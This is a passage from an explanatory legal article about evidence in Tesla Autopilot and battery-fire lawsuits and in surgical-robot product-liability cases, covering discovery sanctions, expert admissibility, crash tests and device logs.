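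The late data could also have changed the estimates of what a better design would have achieved. The plaintiffs said the logs Tesla had withheld included two minutes of radar readings, which would prove the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, about twice the distance at which the camera software identified a vehicle. A driver warned at 350 feet would have had room to react and stop, so an alarm alone could have prevented the crash. But the radar could have detected the Tahoe without identifying it as a parked car. Signs and bridges also produce radar echoes, and carmakers commonly programmed their systems to ignore many echoes from stationary objects so that cars would not brake unnecessarily.

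### The sanctions ruling

The plaintiffs asked for sanctions under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a discovery order. Rule 37(e) would have helped them little because they had recovered the data. They wanted a default judgment or, failing that, an order taking as established that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. They alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the server copy, that Tesla had talked the police investigator out of requesting the snapshot, and that it had later tried to overwrite the data in the car. They also said Tesla had claimed it could not make an annotated video of this crash while it was producing such videos in two California cases. Tesla replied that the magistrate judge's spoken instruction was never a formal order and that its failure was at worst a negligent oversight.

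On April 14, 2025, Judge Bloom refused to enter a default judgment against Tesla, which would have required willful disobedience or bad faith, prejudice to the other side, and a showing that no lesser penalty would be enough. She found that Tesla could have searched more carefully but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She also found that the delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, because trial was three months away and their experts had the data. She refused to treat the defect as established because that would have been almost as drastic as a default judgment. She instead ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts for their work on obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video, because of what she called a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence".

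Because the plaintiffs had recovered the data, they could no longer show that its absence had hurt their case. If a software update had overwritten the chip, the harm would have been much greater, but they would also have lost the proof that the car had sent Tesla anything, and with it most of their evidence of intent. The ruling gives companies only a modest incentive to search carefully, since the penalty was the cost of the extra work Tesla had caused. The greater risk for Tesla was that a jury would hear about its conduct.

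### "Consciousness of guilt" at trial

The jury heard a great deal about how Tesla handled the data after the crash. According to the motion Tesla filed in August 2025, three witnesses testified about nothing else, and the plaintiffs maintained until nearly the end of the trial that this evidence was relevant only to punitive damages. Judge Bloom then ruled that it could not be used for that purpose, because punitive damages in Florida require intentional or grossly negligent conduct that caused the harm, and what Tesla did with the data afterwards could not have caused the crash. But she declined to give the jury a corrective instruction or declare a mistrial, and she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

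The reasoning behind this phrase is that people usually hide evidence because they think it will hurt them, so hiding it is some evidence that the accusation is true. Tesla objected that strict liability concerns the car, not the company's state of mind, so nothing its employees did after the crash could make the 2019 design more or less defective. It added that the judge should have excluded the evidence even if it were slightly relevant, because accusations of a cover-up would inflame the jury.

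Tesla's relevance argument goes a little too far, because a company's private beliefs about its own design are some evidence about that design. The plaintiffs' theory has a more serious weakness, because it depends on deliberate hiding and the judge had already found too little evidence of that. Her finding decided only the sanctions motion, so it did not necessarily prevent jurors from viewing the same facts differently.

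The evidence may well have increased the award. Tesla's motion quotes Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert, who told the press she thought the jury had connected the punitive damages with a "cover up" of data by Tesla. She was not on the jury, so this is an informed guess. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking also told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

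Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and denied a new trial, necessarily rejecting the objection to the data evidence. Insurance Journal and Electrek (2026) both report that, in her view, Tesla had raised no new arguments.

The outside groups supporting Tesla's appeal have concentrated on liability and the size of the award. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The plaintiffs will struggle to counter this by alleging a deliberate cover-up, because Judge Bloom found no willful withholding and ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to enter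 judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cap would reduce the $200 million punitive award to under $130 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, as the company wants.

A ruling that the jury should not have heard the data evidence would probably lead to a new trial. It would not clear Tesla of liability, since the snapshot itself would still be admissible.

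### Who can find and read the data

The plaintiffs got the snapshot without Tesla's help largely through luck. The Highway Patrol had kept the computers for five years, and someone outside the company had spent years taking such computers apart. The deleted files also had not been overwritten, even though the Autopilot unit had been on during the service-center visit. The same approach may not work again, because Tesla, according to greentheonly, has been tightening access to its crash data. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would not be able to extract such a snapshot from a car that crashed today.

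Carmakers have good reasons to lock these computers. The data includes camera footage and a record of where people drive, and an intruder who altered the software might make the car dangerous. But locking them also means nobody else can check a manufacturer's claim that it has no record of a crash. Tesla published the pedal data from Katy within four days, which shows how quickly a manufacturer can retrieve crash data when it wants to.

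Discovery is supposed to correct this imbalance, but it depends on the company searching honestly and competently. Plaintiffs who don't know how a company stores its files can't easily tell whether it has looked in the right place. In *Benavides*, a search of two indexes found nothing although the files were on the servers, and an outsider could not have told whether such a search was dishonest or had honestly failed. Judges can help by ordering a company to describe its search in detail or by appointing a neutral expert to repeat it. They can also have the car's computers copied before anyone turns them on, which would have spared the *Benavides* plaintiffs much of the dispute.

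### Tesla's underbody tests

Manufacturers also control the records of their own safety tests. In *Alcala v. Tesla*, a Florida state case about a battery fire, the parties have been fighting over those records for three years. The most detailed account is flyingpenguin's blog post *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, which is openly hostile to Tesla but quotes the court's findings at length.

In September 2021 Nicholas Garcia was driving a Tesla Model 3 through Coral Gables with Jazmin Alcala in the passenger seat. The car's underside hit a crest in the road, the battery caught fire and the car struck two trees. Garcia and Alcala both died. The event data recorder showed a top speed of 90 mph on a 30 mph street, and Tesla's defense relies on that reading. The Alcala family's case depends on how well the battery pack withstands an impact from below, and much of the evidence on this is in Tesla's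 test files.

In November 2023 the court ordered Tesla to produce its tests on bumps and uneven surfaces. Tesla's lawyers said it had already produced everything. In June 2025 they wrote that they had not located any "test incident reports", even though Tesla's procedures required one for every test run. A Tesla witness then testified that employees could find the reports by clicking links in the company's system. On July 25, four days before a sanctions hearing, Tesla produced 123,000 pages of reports and other test material with the file names removed.

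In October 2025, Judge Michael Robinson ruled that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). He ordered the company to pay the family's related legal fees and costs, including experts' fees, as Electrek also reported. The evidence of intent was much stronger in *Alcala* than in *Benavides*, where a failed index search was at least a plausible explanation for not finding a file. In *Alcala*, Tesla's own witness contradicted the claim that the reports could not be found, and the company had clear written orders to follow.

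The family later asked for case-ending sanctions because Tesla was still refusing to hand over records of its underbody tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. At a hearing in August 2026, Tesla's lawyer said the company had produced 11,000 documents, 9,000 of them test records. He blamed its failures on "copying errors, misunderstandings and false starts" and denied that it had intentionally withheld anything. The special magistrate, retired judge Charles Greene, recommended letting Tesla continue its defense, but with a further award of fees and an adverse jury instruction, flyingpenguin reports. The family's lawyers said jurors would hear that Tesla knew its own tests had shown failures similar to the one in the crash. The instruction would help the family on the point the missing tests might have proved, but Tesla could still argue that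 Garcia's speed caused the deaths. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2026.

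## Expert opinion, crash tests and evidence of other accidents

Even with the crash data, the *Benavides* plaintiffs needed experts to connect it to a cause. The log could not show what a differently designed car would have done, and Florida requires expert testimony on that question.

The plaintiffs had two experts on the car. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, worked mainly from the log. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, drew more on federal investigations, Tesla's public statements and McGee's testimony. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude both as speculative or, failing that, as repetitive. On the charge of repetition, Bloom compared them to a physicist and a quarterback explaining how to throw a football, and said their agreement would persuade a jury more than either of them alone.

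The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida published her rulings in June 2025, less than three weeks before the trial. Judges usually ask whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. Few opinions about car design would pass all four tests, so an engineer may rely on experience instead, but must explain how it leads to the conclusion. Lawyers call an opinion that rests only on the expert's word *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"), and two of Moore's five opinions failed for that reason.

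### Alan Moore's five opinions

Moore's first opinion was that the car did too little to check whether its driver was paying attention. Judge Bloom admitted it because he had based it on the log, which showed that McGee repeatedly failed Tesla's own attention test. She also accepted his inference that McGee was more distracted with Autopilot on, since without it he would have had to steer or drift out of his lane. That inference is plausible, but the log only partly supports it. The car gave attention warnings only while Autopilot was steering, so there is no comparable count of McGee's lapses when he was steering himself.

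Moore's second opinion was that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working outside its operational design domain. He listed the features that put Card Sound Road outside it, including cross traffic, cyclists, pedestrians, a toll booth and the lack of a center divider. He also showed that Tesla could have enforced the limit. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and the software already blocked Autopilot when a door was open, a seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off. The judge found this a reliable basis for calling the design defective.

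The two sides disagreed about how unusual such a restriction was in 2019. Moore said at least two other manufacturers had one. Cummings named General Motors and Ford, but Ford did not launch its system, BlueCruise, until 2021. In its post-trial motion, Tesla counted more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, that limited it to certain roads. The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Tesla said made it a different kind of product. Judge Bloom left that comparison to the jury.

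Third, Moore said the car should have warned McGee or braked when it detected obstacles. Tesla had two good objections. Moore could not name another car that would have done so, and he had conceded several likely reasons why the car did not brake, including the Tahoe's angle, the poor light and the car's speed. The court still allowed the opinion. The plaintiffs could rely on the consumer-expectations test, which does not require comparison with a better design. They were also challenging how Tesla had designed the system to behave, so explaining why it behaved that way did not answer their claim.

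Judge Bloom added that one could infer without further evidence that a warning or braking after detection would probably have prevented the crash. That inference is too hasty for detection of the Tahoe itself, because a driver warned only when the car detected the Tahoe would still have hit it at about 55 mph.

The stop sign gives the plaintiffs a better argument. Cummings found in the annotated video that the car had detected the sign 61.16 meters (about 200 feet) ahead. Tesla's own expert later rebuilt the intersection with the sign 81.5 feet before a traffic light and the Tahoe 56 feet from the light, presumably on the far side. If those measurements match the real road, the car was about 338 feet from the Tahoe when it detected the sign, or 3.7 seconds away at 62 mph. A driver warned at that moment could have reacted and stopped in roughly 300 feet. This calculation is illustrative, and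 no court made it. It also depends on a function that Tesla had not offered, since one of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that no comparable car in 2019 could stop for a stop sign by itself. An audible warning is a smaller demand than automatic braking, but the plaintiffs would still have had to show that ordinary buyers expected one.

The judge excluded Moore's fourth opinion, that Tesla trained new owners too little. Moore had not identified what McGee needed to learn, what training would have made the crash less likely, or what standard Tesla had failed to meet. The plaintiffs pointed out that more than 50 Tesla customers had told Moore they received no training. But that showed only that training was rare, and Moore needed some reason to think it would have helped.

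His fifth opinion, that Tesla had created a significant risk by releasing "beta" software, failed more completely. The word ordinarily describes a product that is nearly finished but not ready for release. Moore did not say what Tesla meant by it or why a beta version would be more dangerous than a final one, and when challenged he said the opinion spoke for itself. Jurors could still hear about beta software from Cummings, because Tesla had not objected to her testimony about it.

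### Would a one-week lockout have prevented the crash?

The weakest part of Moore's reasoning was his proposed remedy for inattention. He said that each lockout should have lasted a week instead of the rest of the drive, and that this would have prevented the crash.

Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the sequence of events. Under Moore's rule, McGee could have had about 13 lockouts at most in the thirteen weeks, rather than 23, because a driver who is already locked out cannot be locked out again. Lengthening each lockout in the real sequence therefore cannot show whether Autopilot would have been available on April 25, 2019. Moore conceded that he could not be certain. Judge Bloom called Tesla's argument persuasive but admitted Moore's opinion, because expert testimony has to be reliable and need not be certain.

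Tesla's objection is weaker than it looks, because McGee had already been locked out once on the final drive. If his habits had stayed the same, either an earlier one-week lockout would still have been in force that evening, or it would have expired and he would have triggered another on the way. Autopilot would have been off at the intersection in both cases. A lockout lasting only for the rest of the trip would also have kept it off that night, provided that he could not cancel it by shifting into park and back.

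Moore argued in the alternative that the threat of a week-long lockout might have changed McGee's habits. McGee made the 100-mile trip between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area two or three times a week, and after a lockout he usually had Autopilot running again within minutes. Moore reasoned that a driver so attached to Autopilot would have paid more attention to avoid losing it for a week. He supported this with what he called an empirical study of people who owned Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which had similar lockout rules. Tesla objected that the study consisted of chance conversations, with no record of names, dates or cars. The judge agreed that it was hardly an empirical study, but she accepted the conversations as part of Moore's professional experience. She added that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension and would find it hard to argue that it had done so without considering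 the safety benefit.

Drivers could avoid lockouts without watching the road, which weakens the case for this alternative. McGee passed the car's steering-wheel test even while reaching for his phone, so fear of a longer lockout might have taught him only to keep one hand on the wheel. With Autopilot off, he would have had to steer, which makes it harder to search the floor. But drivers without Autopilot drop their phones too, and Moore accepted that some of them run that same stop sign.

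The uncertainties also multiply. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that the longer lockout would have left McGee either without Autopilot or more careful about using it, and a 60 percent chance that he would then have looked up in time. Each step is more likely than not, but together they give only a 48 percent chance that he would have avoided the crash, which is not enough to meet the burden of proof. These percentages are invented, and nobody asked the jurors for any, but they show why Moore's opinion about restricted roads was stronger. A car that refused to run Autopilot on Card Sound Road would certainly have left McGee steering for himself, so only the second uncertainty would remain, and a 60 percent chance would be enough.

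Nobody can rerun McGee's drive under a different lockout rule, as engineers sometimes can with an AI agent's task. Cummings thought the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would "probably" have had McGee suspended on the day of the crash. NHTSA later noted 20 crashes after the recall. Nobody can tell from that number whether the stricter rules made drivers more attentive without knowing how many miles those cars had driven, or how many crashes there would have been under the old rules.

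Judge Bloom treated most of these problems as matters of weight, meaning that jurors should decide how much they damaged the testimony. After the verdict, Tesla objected that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop exactly this. The objection has some merit because, although the judge recognized that the plaintiffs had to show their experts' testimony was admissible, most of the decisions she relied on predated the amendment. But the amended rule still doesn't require certainty, and Moore had explained each step from the log to his conclusion. Judge Bloom later upheld the verdict with both experts' testimony intact.

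### Mary Cummings and the cost of having no expert

Tesla failed to exclude any of Cummings's main opinions. Like Moore, she said that Autopilot should not have been usable on that road. Her additional reason was that, according to the owner's manual, Tesla labeled barriers for its computer vision system only on or near freeways and highways, so in her view the system was effectively unable to detect some obstacles on other roads. Tesla replied that no industry standard required the restriction, but in Florida, following an industry standard is only evidence that a product was not defective.

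The judge rejected Tesla's objection to Cummings's opinion on driver monitoring. Tesla argued that any delay in its hands-off warnings was irrelevant because McGee had a hand on the wheel. The judge replied that this was "precisely the problem". Cummings's opinion was that a camera watching the driver's face would have detected what the steering wheel could not. Tesla later pointed out that only four cars in 2019 had such cameras, which bears on whether buyers would have expected one.

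Cummings could not say how Tesla should have designed the system that failed to warn or brake, and she suggested asking the company's engineers. The judge let her testify that the car had not behaved as a buyer would expect, because that did not require her to know how its programs interacted. An expert can support a design claim without explaining why the system acted as it did, at least in a state that accepts the consumer-expectations test. Cummings's answer would have been a serious weakness in a state where the plaintiff must always prove a better design.

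Cummings also testified on training, the subject on which Moore had failed, and like Moore she had no study to support her. She cited McGee's testimony that he had received no training, and an admission by Tesla's experts that drivers mostly learned the system by trial and error. This evidence was not much stronger than Moore's, but she explained how the lack of training could have led to the crash. McGee believed that the car would stop for obstacles, and a driver who knew its limits would probably have taken fewer risks.

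The weakest point in her testimony, which the other expert's shared, was the lack of a specific study showing that drivers using Autopilot were more likely than other drivers to look away and reach for dropped objects. She conceded this, but pointed to recent data showing that Tesla drivers disengage significantly from driving once Autopilot is on, and to federal findings that the system made drivers complacent. This evidence was about drivers in general, so applying it to McGee was a judgment that the jury was free to reject. The judge considered several remarks from her deposition inflammatory and barred her from repeating them.

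Tesla argued after the trial that the case would fail without Moore and Cummings, and it was probably right. In a New York case reported in January 2026, a claim about a Tesla touchscreen failed because the plaintiff had no expert, even though most jurors know touchscreens far better than braking software. Plaintiffs in surgical robot cases have lost for the same reason. Moore's conversations with Tesla owners look less like a weakness beside those cases, because a plaintiff without an expert may never reach a jury, while an expert who explains the basis for an opinion can get it to one even if that basis is thin, though cross-examination may then expose it.

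### Ryan Harrington's crash tests

Tesla used experiments to answer the claim that its car should have warned McGee or braked. Its expert Ryan Harrington tested three other 2019 cars (a Mercedes-Benz S560, a Subaru Legacy and a Volvo S60), but no Tesla, to see whether their collision warnings and automatic emergency brakes would have done better.

| Phase | Conditions | Target | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
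| 1 | Daylight, 25 mph | Rear of a dummy car in the same lane | Excluded |
| 2 | Night, about 60 mph | Side of a dummy car, then of a 2010 Tahoe, then of a Tahoe partly hidden by road signs | Admitted |
| 3 | Night, McGee's speed | Side of a black 2010 Tahoe behind road signs, with a stop sign and a flashing red light | Admitted |

The plaintiffs wanted all three phases excluded under the rule of substantial similarity, the US test of whether an experiment or another accident is close enough to the disputed event to be used as evidence. The conditions must be close enough for a fair comparison on the issue the experiment addresses, but they need not be identical. Courts make an exception for experiments that only demonstrate a scientific principle, such as the physics of a rollover, because jurors are unlikely to mistake them for a re-enactment.

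Tesla claimed a similar exception for the first two phases, saying that they showed only what technology existed in 2019. Judge Bloom disagreed and required every phase to resemble the crash, because each one encouraged jurors to infer that no car on the market could have avoided it.

The daylight runs were too easy to have any bearing on the dispute over McGee's car. The test cars were going nearly 40 mph slower and approached the back of a target in their own lane, whereas McGee's car would have had to react at night to the side of a vehicle outside its lane. But Harrington called these runs a demonstration of "nominal" performance, so they probably served as a control, showing that the warnings and brakes worked in ordinary conditions. With the runs excluded, jurors have less reason to believe that a car that gave no warning at night had a working system.

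In the second phase, a human driver headed straight for the target, then steered away at a cone 141 feet short of it, about 1.6 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs objected that this left out the collision, the stop sign and the flashing light. The judge found the test similar enough to the crash because this phase tested only the warning, which should have sounded before the driver turned. That reasoning is convincing because a driver at 60 mph who takes a second and a half to react covers 132 feet in that time, so a warning after the cone would have been nearly useless.

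A robot drove the car in the third phase so that it could hit the Tahoe if its brakes did not stop it. Harrington matched the Tahoe's paint code and used footage from McGee's car to time the flashing light. The plaintiffs pointed out that the track had no real T-intersection or guardrails, and that some road signs were four feet wide or high instead of eight. Judge Bloom said that they could raise these differences in cross-examination.

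She was more troubled that Harrington had switched off driver assistance in every test car. Whether that matched the crash depended on how much of the system McGee had overridden with the accelerator, which the parties disputed and the jury had to decide. She therefore admitted the tests and planned to tell jurors that driver assistance had been off in all of them. If they concluded that it had been fully working in McGee's car, they could discount the results. Neither setting would have matched the crash exactly, because both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree.

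According to Tesla, none of the three models tested could have avoided a collision at McGee's speed. This was strong evidence about the braking theory, and the plaintiffs never produced a 2019 car that would have stopped. But three models are a small sample, and the speed at impact also matters because a car that can't avoid a crash may still slow down enough to make it survivable. The tests also measured cars that manufacturers were selling, while Florida's state-of-the-art statute refers to scientific and technical knowledge, which may have been ahead of those cars.

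Most importantly, a jury could accept all of Harrington's results and still find Tesla liable, because the tests could not rebut the plaintiffs' other theories. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, or had detected that McGee was looking at the floor, McGee might have braked himself long before any emergency system was needed.

### Other crashes

The plaintiffs also wanted jurors to know that Teslas had crashed in similar ways before. The day before the trial began, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) let them introduce three crashes:

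- In 2016 Joshua Brown crashed a 2015 Model S with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs attributed the crash partly to his over-reliance on the system.
- In Kanagawa, Japan, a Model X was following a slower vehicle, which moved aside to pass an obstruction. The Tesla sped up to its set speed and failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians.
- A few months before the Key Largo crash, a driver named Banner turned on Autopilot in a Model 3 about ten seconds before impact and took his hands off the wheel. The car went under the trailer of a truck that was crossing the highway, at 68 mph, and lost its roof.

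Tesla replied that none of these drivers had been pressing the accelerator, reaching for a dropped object or holding the wheel, and that none had hit a vehicle standing sideways beside the road. Those differences were real, but Judge Bloom held that their importance depended on what the plaintiffs were trying to prove. Pressing the accelerator matters a great deal to whether the emergency brake should have worked, but much less to whether Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention. All three drivers had stopped paying attention; one was watching a movie and another was asleep. Because the plaintiffs alleged several defects, a difference that affected only one defect was not enough to exclude evidence of the crashes.

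The same order excluded evidence of 229 other accidents. NHTSA had described 211 of them in a report on frontal crashes with Autopilot in use, and the other 18 came from Tesla's written admissions in discovery. The judge had asked for basic facts about each accident, including the model and year of the car, the date, the type of collision and any differences in the software, but the plaintiffs had not supplied them. They argued that in every case Autopilot had been on and had failed to prevent the crash, and the driver had not been paying enough attention. This argument was too general to show whether the circumstances were similar.

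A week later, during the trial, the judge partly reversed herself in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She allowed Tesla's admissions that it knew of similar accidents, because a fact a party has formally admitted counts as established, but she barred the plaintiffs from going into detail about the crashes. According to Tesla's motion, the company had admitted knowing of eight; the number in her order is 18. She also allowed evidence of the crashes in the NHTSA report that happened before McGee's, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a danger.

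### Proof of a defect and proof of notice

Notice means that the manufacturer knew, or had enough information to know, about a possible danger. It is easier to prove than a defect. Other crashes help prove a defect only if the same flaw probably caused them, so the details have to match closely. A crash report can put the manufacturer on notice even if the crash later turns out to have had a different cause, because the report gives the manufacturer a reason to investigate.

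For that reason Judge Bloom applied a looser version of the substantial similarity test to the NHTSA crashes, requiring only that each involve an inattentive driver using Autopilot and an object directly in the car's path. She also relied on a 2023 filing in which Tesla told NHTSA that the problem of inattentive drivers applied to every model with any version of Autopilot. The filing was evidence that the crashes had something in common, but not of what Tesla knew in 2019.

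Software updates also extend the period in which notice matters. With an ordinary product, a warning that arrives after the sale may come too late to affect the design. Tesla could update its cars remotely, so the judge reasoned that reports received after McGee bought his car could still be relevant if they arrived before the crash. This reasoning is in some tension with Florida's state-of-the-art statute, which is based on the time of manufacture. The two can be reconciled if the later reports are used only to judge the company's conduct, not the car's condition when it left the factory.

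Tesla objected that the Eleventh Circuit has never accepted a looser test for notice. It cited *Henderson v. Ford Motor Co.* (2023), in which that court applied the ordinary test to a question about what the manufacturer knew or could foresee. According to Tesla, the decisions supporting Judge Bloom either came from other circuits or concerned what a party must hand over in discovery, where the standard is lower than for evidence a jury may hear. Tesla added that formally admitting an accident happened does not make it relevant, and that the judge herself had found no proof that those crashes were similar.

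By Tesla's account, the judge told jurors to consider the earlier accidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused any of them or that the circumstances were substantially similar. That was stricter than her pretrial ruling, which had found three of the crashes substantially similar. The plaintiffs could still argue for punitive damages on the ground that Tesla had ignored a string of similar accidents to expand its market. Jurors would have found it hard to accept that argument without assuming that Autopilot had caused those accidents.

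The number of crashes is also poor evidence of how dangerous the system was. A widely used safety feature will be on during many accidents even if it prevents more than it causes. The plaintiffs would have needed crash rates for comparable drivers on comparable roads to show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous, but not to show that Tesla had heard about drivers who stopped paying attention.

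Knowing about a danger is not enough to justify punitive damages. In 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled that the evidence in a lawsuit over the Banner crash could not support them, because Tesla's features were state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Tesla argues that this ruling should have decided the same question in *Benavides*. Judge Bloom had distinguished the Banner case before trial, partly because she saw no sign that the court there had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger or could fix it. Tesla says the Banner plaintiff had offered much the same evidence.

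Juries may not examine many of the other crashes in detail. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a series of pending cases after the *Benavides* verdict. A later plaintiff who cites one of those crashes will have to show how it happened without the findings a trial might have produced.

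## Witnesses and medical records in surgical robot cases

Surgical robots can record at least as much about an operation as a car records about a crash, but patients who sue over them have mostly relied on what surgeons remembered and wrote down. The patients were under anesthetic, so they cannot testify about what happened during surgery.

### How the robot works and what it can record

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes three main parts: a console for the surgeon, a cart of vision equipment, and a patient cart with four arms. The surgeon watches a magnified image and moves two hand controllers, and the arms copy those movements inside the patient. A clutch pedal disconnects the controllers so that the surgeon can reposition their hands. Other pedals send electric current through the instruments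 to cut tissue or seal blood vessels.

A surgeon directs the robot's movements, so explaining why an instrument moved should usually be easier than explaining why a car failed to brake. The older da Vinci Si can output the positions of the hand controllers and the instruments separately, and *Temporal clustering of surgical activities in robot-assisted surgery* used both. If an instrument moved without a matching hand movement, that would suggest a fault in the machine, while a match would suggest that the surgeon caused the movement. The paper's data also included when the surgeon applied current and whether the surgeon's head was in the console.

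Researchers have used a device called the dVLogger to record motion and pedal use from surgical robots 50 times a second, alongside video, according to *Acquisition and usage of robotic surgical data for machine learning analysis* (Hashemi, Svendsen and colleagues, 2023). The device is available only by permission. The newest model of robot, the da Vinci 5, automatically sends similar data to Intuitive's cloud service. For *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, Umezawa, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) retrieved this data for two prostate operations and matched it to the video. In one operation, the surgeon activated the energy pedals 769 times during 166 minutes at the console.

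The da Vinci 5 also measures how hard the instruments press. The platform reports every force above 6.5 newtons as "≥ 6.5 N", and nobody has shown that this level injures tissue. From these readings, a court could learn that a surgeon pulled hard at a certain moment, but not whether the pull tore anything.

Logs can also be incomplete. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* excluded 34 of its initial 132 operations on the hinotori, a Japanese robot, because their motion logs were incomplete, mainly due to network faults.

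### Error messages in *Mracek*

On June 9, 2005, Roland Mracek had surgery for prostate cancer at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania. During the operation, the da Vinci robot used by his surgeon, David McGinnis, began showing error messages. According to Kelly (2009), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, the team restarted the robot several times and phoned technical support, and an Intuitive representative came into the operating room to help. One arm seemed to be malfunctioning, so they switched to another, which worked for a while and then failed too. McGinnis tried to use only the camera arm, but it would not move. He stopped using the robot at about 10:45 and finished with ordinary keyhole instruments, which took another 45 minutes to set up.

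Mracek was left with erectile dysfunction and daily pain, which he blamed on the delay and the change of method. When Intuitive asked for summary judgment, he had no expert. His evidence was McGinnis's report of the operation and a urologist's notes of later visits.

The plaintiff argued that he did not need an expert, because any juror could see that a machine that flashes error messages and stops working is defective. Judge Robert Kelly compared the robot with the products in two earlier cases. Jurors could decide without an expert that a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades needed a guard, but they needed one to decide whether a bread truck's bumper was badly designed. Kelly considered the robot more complex than the bumper.

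The messages showed that the robot had detected a problem, but not what had caused it. A design flaw, a worn part, poor maintenance or a setup mistake by hospital staff could each have produced the messages, and Intuitive would not have been liable for all of these causes. McGinnis described the failure without explaining it, and nobody claimed he was an expert on how the robot worked. Kelly added that McGinnis might have used the same robot in dozens of earlier operations without trouble. That would suggest a fault that developed after the sale, although some design flaws appear only occasionally. Pennsylvania lets a plaintiff infer a defect from a malfunction, but only with evidence that rules out misuse and other reasonable causes, and Mracek had no such evidence.

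Mracek also had no evidence that the breakdown had injured him. Removing the prostate often causes erectile dysfunction even when the equipment works, so he needed a doctor to say that he would probably have avoided it with a working robot. Neither doctor had written that. The urologist had called the operation "very successful" and listed the dysfunction as the only remaining problem. Mracek said both doctors would testify at trial, but he had to produce evidence of causation before then.

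The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, upheld the decision. *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (Barry, 2010) treated the lack of evidence that the robot's malfunction caused the injury as the most important gap. Neither opinion refers to the robot's own log. Error codes might have identified the failed part and helped an expert rule out other explanations. But they could not have shown how a 45-minute delay affected Mracek's nerves, so the log alone would not have saved his claim.

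### A broken hand control in California

Part of the hand grip came off the robot's console during Donald Gates's prostate operation at Sutter General Hospital. His surgeons could not finish with the robot, and the staff completed the operation through a conventional incision. A California court refused summary judgment to both Intuitive and the hospital, so his claim survived, according to the rulings reproduced in Lawzilla's *Donald Gates vs. Sutter General Hospital*.

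The difference was partly procedural. In federal court, Intuitive only had to point out that Mracek lacked evidence. In California, it had to show that Gates could not reasonably obtain any, and it relied on his inability to name a defect. The judge gave this little weight because Intuitive itself argued that only an expert could identify one. Gates also blamed the change of method for scarring and a longer recovery, which are much easier to connect to an incision than erectile dysfunction is. Intuitive's argument about his low testosterone did not address those injuries.

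The hospital argued that the broken part must have been intact when the operation began, because a robot with that damage would not have powered on. The judge accepted that this might clear the staff of breaking it beforehand. But one of them could still have broken it during surgery. A startup log might have confirmed the hospital's timing, but it would not have ruled out that possibility. The evidence before the court was mainly depositions (sworn interviews before trial) and a forensic engineer's inspection of a similar part.

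### Burns that nobody saw

Many claims against Intuitive concern its electrically powered scissors. Current is supposed to leave only at the tip, but tiny cracks in the insulation can let it escape along the shaft and burn nearby tissue. The surgeon may be unable to see the cracks or the burn. Intuitive recalled two versions of the scissors in 2013 because of such cracks.

Elmitha Pierre suffered a bowel injury in January 2014 during a hysterectomy performed with a newer version of the device. In *Pierre v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the evidence came largely from her surgeon, Yat-Min Chen, and much of it helped Intuitive. Chen had seen no electric arc and no damage to the scissors. He thought it more likely that current from a pair of forceps had reached the bowel through a metal suction tube, and he recalled that only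 the forceps were live when the injury happened.

Chen had shown a video of the operation to an instructor who taught a course for Intuitive, and the instructor told him that arcing had probably caused the damage. By Chen's account, the instructor, who had since died, did not say which instrument the arc came from. The court excluded the remark as hearsay, and Chen could not adopt it as his own opinion because he had not written an expert report.

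Pierre had enough evidence for a jury to consider whether the scissors were defective, including reports of problems in other operations and an expert who proposed a safer design. She lost because she could not show that a defect had caused her injury, since reports of arcing in other patients did not prove that it had happened to her.

An expert could have checked Chen's memory against the robot's record of pedal use, and perhaps against the video, because the surgeon's screen shows when an instrument is live. On the da Vinci Si, lines on that instrument's side of the screen turn orange. Hashemi and colleagues published software that detects such signals. If the recording in *Pierre* included them, an expert could have checked which instrument was live without any data from Intuitive. Neither the pedal record nor the video would have shown whether current leaked through a crack.

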